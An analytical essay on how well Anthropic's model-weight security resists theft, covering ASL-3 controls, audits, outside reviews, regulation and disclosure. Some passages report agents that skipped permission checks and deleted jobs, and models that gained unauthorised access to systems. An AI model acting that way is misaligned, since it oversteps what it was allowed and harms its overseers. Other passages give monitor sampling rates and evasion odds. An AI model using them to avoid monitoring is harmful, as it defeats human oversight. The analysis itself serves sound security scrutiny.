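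Anthropic treats states and the ten or so other groups as out of scope because a model at this level shouldn't add much to the harm they can already do. That makes sense for a state with its own weapons scientists, but not for a thief who passes the weights on. An employee who posted them online would give them to the people ASL-3 is meant to keep them from. Anthropic doesn't apply this reason to insiders, and says only that it considers them out of scope and is working on better protection.

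Anthropic has some controls even against thieves it leaves out of scope. Employees who need the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These controls would hinder a researcher acting alone, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they would do so enough.

The standard must also be met on other companies' premises, and Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls. If its definition of an insider includes partners' staff, a cloud company's administrator with access to the servers that process the weights would be out of scope too.

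### How complete were the controls in 2025?

Anthropic described several of its 2025 controls as unfinished. The most distinctive was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic called this control "preliminary" and expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights undetected. The May 2025 limits were therefore probably too high to do this.

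Anthropic didn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't compare it with RAND's example of 1% of the weights a year. They do know that the control was in place and that its designers weren't yet satisfied with it.

Other entries also have limits. Anthropic says its devices run only approved software, and that this and monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". The first item on its list of further work was "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Every large company has exceptions, but Anthropic didn't say how many it had or whether any allowed access to the weights.

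The report also makes a firmer claim about misuse than about theft. It states that Anthropic believes its measures make it robust to persistent attempts at misuse, as its policy requires, but the discussion of security includes no equivalent statement. Anthropic announced that it had implemented the security standard, and the report supports this mostly by matching measures to the standard's criteria. The conclusion adds that Anthropic is "not declaring that we have achieved total assurance".

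One of the criteria is the share of employees who work on security or related jobs. Anthropic expected the standard to require 5–10%, and reported 5.2%. This shows that the company was spending money on security, but it doesn't measure the controls those employees built or how well the controls resist attackers.

### What have outsiders checked?

#### Certificates and design audits

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it held a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certificates under ISO 27001, ISO 42001 (for managing AI systems) and CSA STAR Level 2 (for cloud security). None of these schemes assesses whether a particular attacker could steal a model.

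Outside auditors also reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic calls important suggestions. This review is more relevant because it covered the controls that protect the weights. But Anthropic doesn't name the auditors or say what they suggested, and a review of an initial design can't show how the finished controls work in practice.

The ASL-3 standard itself asks for more than this, though only in the form of plans. Anthropic has to "develop plans" for audits, which it expects to include:

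- independent validation of its analysis of threats;
- an audit of a sample of controls to see whether they operate effectively;
- periodic, broad tests by independent red-teamers who are well known in the industry and have done well in competitions.

If Anthropic carries out these plans and publishes enough of the results, outsiders will have real evidence about how well its security resists attackers. But the criterion as written doesn't require any test before Anthropic declares the standard met, and it doesn't specify what testers must fail to do for Anthropic to pass. RAND's SL3 list is similarly unclear about whether a developer must pass a test or only hold one.

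Anthropic reports that it used red-team exercises to find gaps, and that penetration testers simulate attacks on it. An earlier plan, from October 2024, included simulated insider and supply-chain attacks as well as decoys that look like model weights. These are the right kinds of test, but an outsider can't use them to estimate how likely a theft is without knowing how much effort the testers made, what access they started with and what they found.

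#### Reviews by METR

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen material that Anthropic doesn't publish. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. Both reviews show that a company can let outsiders read sensitive analysis and publish their opinion of it, but neither involved an attempt to steal weights.

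METR has also come closer to testing resistance to attackers. One of its staff spent three weeks between February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI, according to ai.rud.is. They found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by the time of its August report.

That test took three person-weeks, about 2% of the 160 that a full test against an OC3 group might take, and it targeted the monitoring. Even so, one person found flaws that the company's own staff had missed, which is a good reason to let more outsiders look for them.

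### What did the 2026 policy change?

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now separates its own plans from what it recommends to the industry. It argues that one careful company can't keep overall risk low if its competitors don't do the same.

For models that might help with known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". Under the accompanying recommendation, which concerns an outcome rather than controls, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee that it will.

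Asking for an argument is an improvement in one respect, because reviewers can challenge an argument in ways they can't challenge a list. But the recommendation also assumes weaker attackers than before. At this stage it suggests precautions against "opportunistic" theft, whereas ASL-3 in 2025 named organised crime and corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 partly makes up for this, as long as outsiders can see whether the company keeps it.

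Anthropic's policy mentions SL4 in its recommendations for two groups of models, but the company hasn't promised to reach it. The first group could stand in for rare experts in developing new weapons, and the second could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations. Its own security plans for the second group are ambitious research projects and better records of internal AI development, and it describes such goals as "not hard commitments".

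In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic judges that ASL-3 as a whole "did prove feasible". Feasible here means the company managed to put the standard into practice, not that the standard would stop a thief.

#### When does the policy require outside review?

The new policy requires a full outside review only if the risk report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can also ask for a review. It hadn't done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* in the newsletter thezvi.

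The independence rules are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed and can publish their disagreements.

The reviewers still assess a document. Anthropic's policy asks for experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, not in breaking into networks, although the company can divide a report among specialists. A reviewer might say that the argument for weight security is weak or relies on tests nobody has run, but wouldn't find an unrecorded copy of the weights on a forgotten server.

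The policy also provides for an outside reviewer to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it even if its security had failed to prevent the theft of a model.

### Safeguards that didn't operate everywhere

Anthropic's August report describes several safeguards that didn't cover everything they should have. None of the incidents involved stolen weights, but an outsider who had relied on the company's earlier statements would have thought the safeguards were more complete than they were.

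The largest gap was in the filters that block dangerous biological information, a central part of ASL-3. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters were off for contractors who rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the model in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught.

The protection and the means of noticing its absence therefore failed for the same reason. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It also had to correct an earlier risk rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

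The same article reports that in April an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an access key and used models they weren't supposed to use, including Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The intrusion at Microsoft was also found by an outsider, the State Department.

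In a third incident, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, so people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but ai.rud.is reports that monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses sensitive clusters.

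Coverage figures make such gaps easier to judge, because a company can truthfully say it monitors its agents even if it checks few of their actions. One of Anthropic's monitors examines 25% of important actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If an agent needed 20 exchanges in that other traffic to copy something valuable, and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance that it would examine at least one of them would be about 4%.

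Problems can also start at a partner. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. An audit limited to Anthropic's own systems would have missed the misconfiguration.

The company deserves some credit for publishing all this. A developer that disclosed nothing would look more secure but might be much less so, and comparing companies by the number of problems they admit would penalize those that look for problems.

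### What do the laws ask for?

SaferAI's study describes two legal regimes that refer to companies' safety frameworks, and both begin by asking for a document.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. It's legally unclear what counts as a violation.

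A law like California's is much easier to enforce when a developer promises specific controls than when it promises resistance to attackers. Suppose a developer states in its framework that two people approve all access to the weights. A single log entry showing access with only one approval would disprove this. If the developer instead states that it is highly protected against most attackers, even a successful theft might not disprove the claim, since "most" allows for exceptions.

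Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer that promised to run a 16-week red-team test every year and publish the result would give the public something valuable but take on a legal risk that its competitors had avoided. The fine for breaking one such promise would be about half the cost of the OC3 test outlined earlier (nearly $2 million), so bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

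It may not be clear which document the law applies to. Anthropic says it addresses legal requirements such as those of SB 53 in compliance frameworks separate from its better-known policy, so a reader who wants to know what the company could be fined for has to find the relevant framework.

The frameworks SaferAI studied often leave decisions open with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors. SaferAI recommends that each company set a measurable threshold for how well its protections work and link it to a measure of how dangerous the model is. For weight security, the threshold could be a result in a specified red-team test, so that a regulator could check a company's promise to resist attackers.

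### Would the current proposals test resistance?

#### Assurance levels for audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify AI companies' safety and security claims. They want the audits to cover risks including model theft. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit provides.

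At the lower AALs, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. AAL-2, the recommended near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to confidential information and a broader view of the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

The AAL scale describes how far to trust an auditor's findings, while RAND's scale describes the attacker that a system should stop. An AAL-4 audit could establish with near certainty that a developer has every control on the SL2 list, but the developer's security would still be weak. An AAL-1 audit of a claim to resist OC4 would provide little evidence that the claim is true.

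Whether such an audit tests resistance therefore depends on what the company claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's statements and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An auditor can verify a claim to have 100 controls without attacking anything, but needs evidence from attempted attacks to verify a claim to stop criminal syndicates. The proposal helps here by letting auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of having to accept the company's.

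It also addresses several weaknesses of ordinary audits. Findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs at the companies they audit. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors, as the PCAOB does for financial audits. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, and those organisations might gain from a larger market for audits.

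#### Auditing in the 2026 security agenda

In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Gekker and colleagues say the aim is to have systematic ways to "audit and verify the security of AI companies and systems".

The red-team specifications described earlier are a separate project in the agenda, but it would make sense to develop them together with the audit protocol. If the protocol didn't refer to a red-team specification, each auditor would have to decide whether attempted attacks were necessary and how hard the testers should try, and could pass a developer on documents alone. With a common specification, an auditor could report that testers of a given strength had failed to break in, and a second auditor could repeat the test.

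#### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's highest level, SL5, into specific requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so it lists what a developer would have to add or change.

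The first version concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. Its main requirements include:

- a network with no connection to outside networks;
- separate enclaves within it for systems that handle the weights directly, each in a single building and running only approved code;
- a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which should prevent theft even if other defences fail;
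- two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on links between buildings;
- five levels of vetting for staff, with two people present in the most sensitive areas.

The separate suppliers and the physical limit are attempts to provide the independence between layers that RAND asks for.

The draft is much more precise than RAND's list, which makes it easier to audit, but it doesn't make SL5 easier to demonstrate. Thiergart and colleagues keep RAND's cautious definition of a system that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states. They leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. They also report that current AI chips fall short of what SL5 needs, partly because commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attack.

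The ten groups of controls in the draft don't include NIST's assessment and authorisation group, which contains NIST's main requirements for penetration tests and red-team exercises. The plan is to add most controls from existing high-security standards later, so the omission isn't a decision to do without these tests. Until then, a developer could meet the draft's requirements without undergoing the tests that RAND lists at SL5.

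The draft adapts US government rules for rooms where people handle secret information, and its version lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the building. This is practical, because no government body accredits buildings for AI companies, but it also weakens the outside check by letting the developer approve its own work. A later version of the draft could require an independent organisation to confirm the approval.

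The task force consulted Anthropic's deputy head of security, OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind, among others. They can judge what is practical inside an AI company, but their employers would have to pay for the requirements.

Thiergart and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about how much protection the most valuable models need. They give a developer close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for SL5. In its policy, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can automate such research. It also wants to keep the weights from thieves backed by "top-tier states". But SL4 is aimed only at those states' standard operations, so it wouldn't cover an attack by a state that had made the model one of its top few targets.

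### How much can developers safely disclose?

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of their defences secret. A thief who knew the exact limit on outgoing data could stay just below it, and one who knew which employees were exempt from a control could target them. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic withheld details of specific weaknesses in its monitoring partly to keep them out of the training data of future AI models, which could otherwise use them to avoid being caught.

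Secrecy can make a published claim nearly useless. The August report lists ten controls that protect the weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. It withholds caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. If every set of six is equally likely, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the two controls named here has a hidden caveat. For any three controls, the chance is 97%. A reader can't tell whether a hidden caveat concerns a minor delay in installing software or a cluster where the control doesn't work.

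Much of what the public needs to know would be of little use to someone trying to steal model weights. The ratings below are judgements, and a developer might reasonably change some of them.

| Information | Use to the public | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the test, when, and against which standard | High | Low |
| The testers' working time and starting access | High | Low |
| Whether the testers reached the weights | High | Some, until the developer fixes the flaws |
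| The share of serious flaws that the developer has fixed | High | Low |
| Which parts of the company the test left out | High | Some |
| Exact transfer limits and alert settings | Moderate | High |
| Unfixed flaws and the names of exempt staff | Low | High |

A developer could publish the first four items after a delay of a few months. The security of its weights should not depend on keeping secret details such as how long the last red-team test took. RAND already advises developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have studied their systems closely.

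For the more sensitive items, Brundage and colleagues recommend the arrangement financial auditors use. The auditor sees the confidential details and publishes a conclusion, and the full report goes to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator. METR's reviews suggest that AI companies can do this too.

Anthropic's policy already provides for sharing the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, so five outside reviewers would add at most 2.5% to the number of people who could leak it. It might be easier to steal the report from the reviewers than from employees if they kept it on poorly protected computers, as Target's contractor did with its login. Anthropic could avoid this by having them read it in its offices.

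Disclosure also has to cover failed tests. In the earlier example, one clean test raised an audited developer's estimated chance of resisting an OC3 attack from 44% to 70%, because 90% of developers that would resist the attack got a clean test, compared with only 30% of vulnerable developers. If every developer instead commissions three independent tests and publishes only a clean one, about 66% of the vulnerable developers (1 − 0.7³) and nearly all of the resistant ones will have a clean test to publish. A published clean test then raises the estimate only to 54%.

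A developer can prevent this by announcing each test before it starts, naming the testers and the date the result is expected. Outsiders would then notice if a result never appeared. The developer should still keep the test's starting date from most of its security staff.
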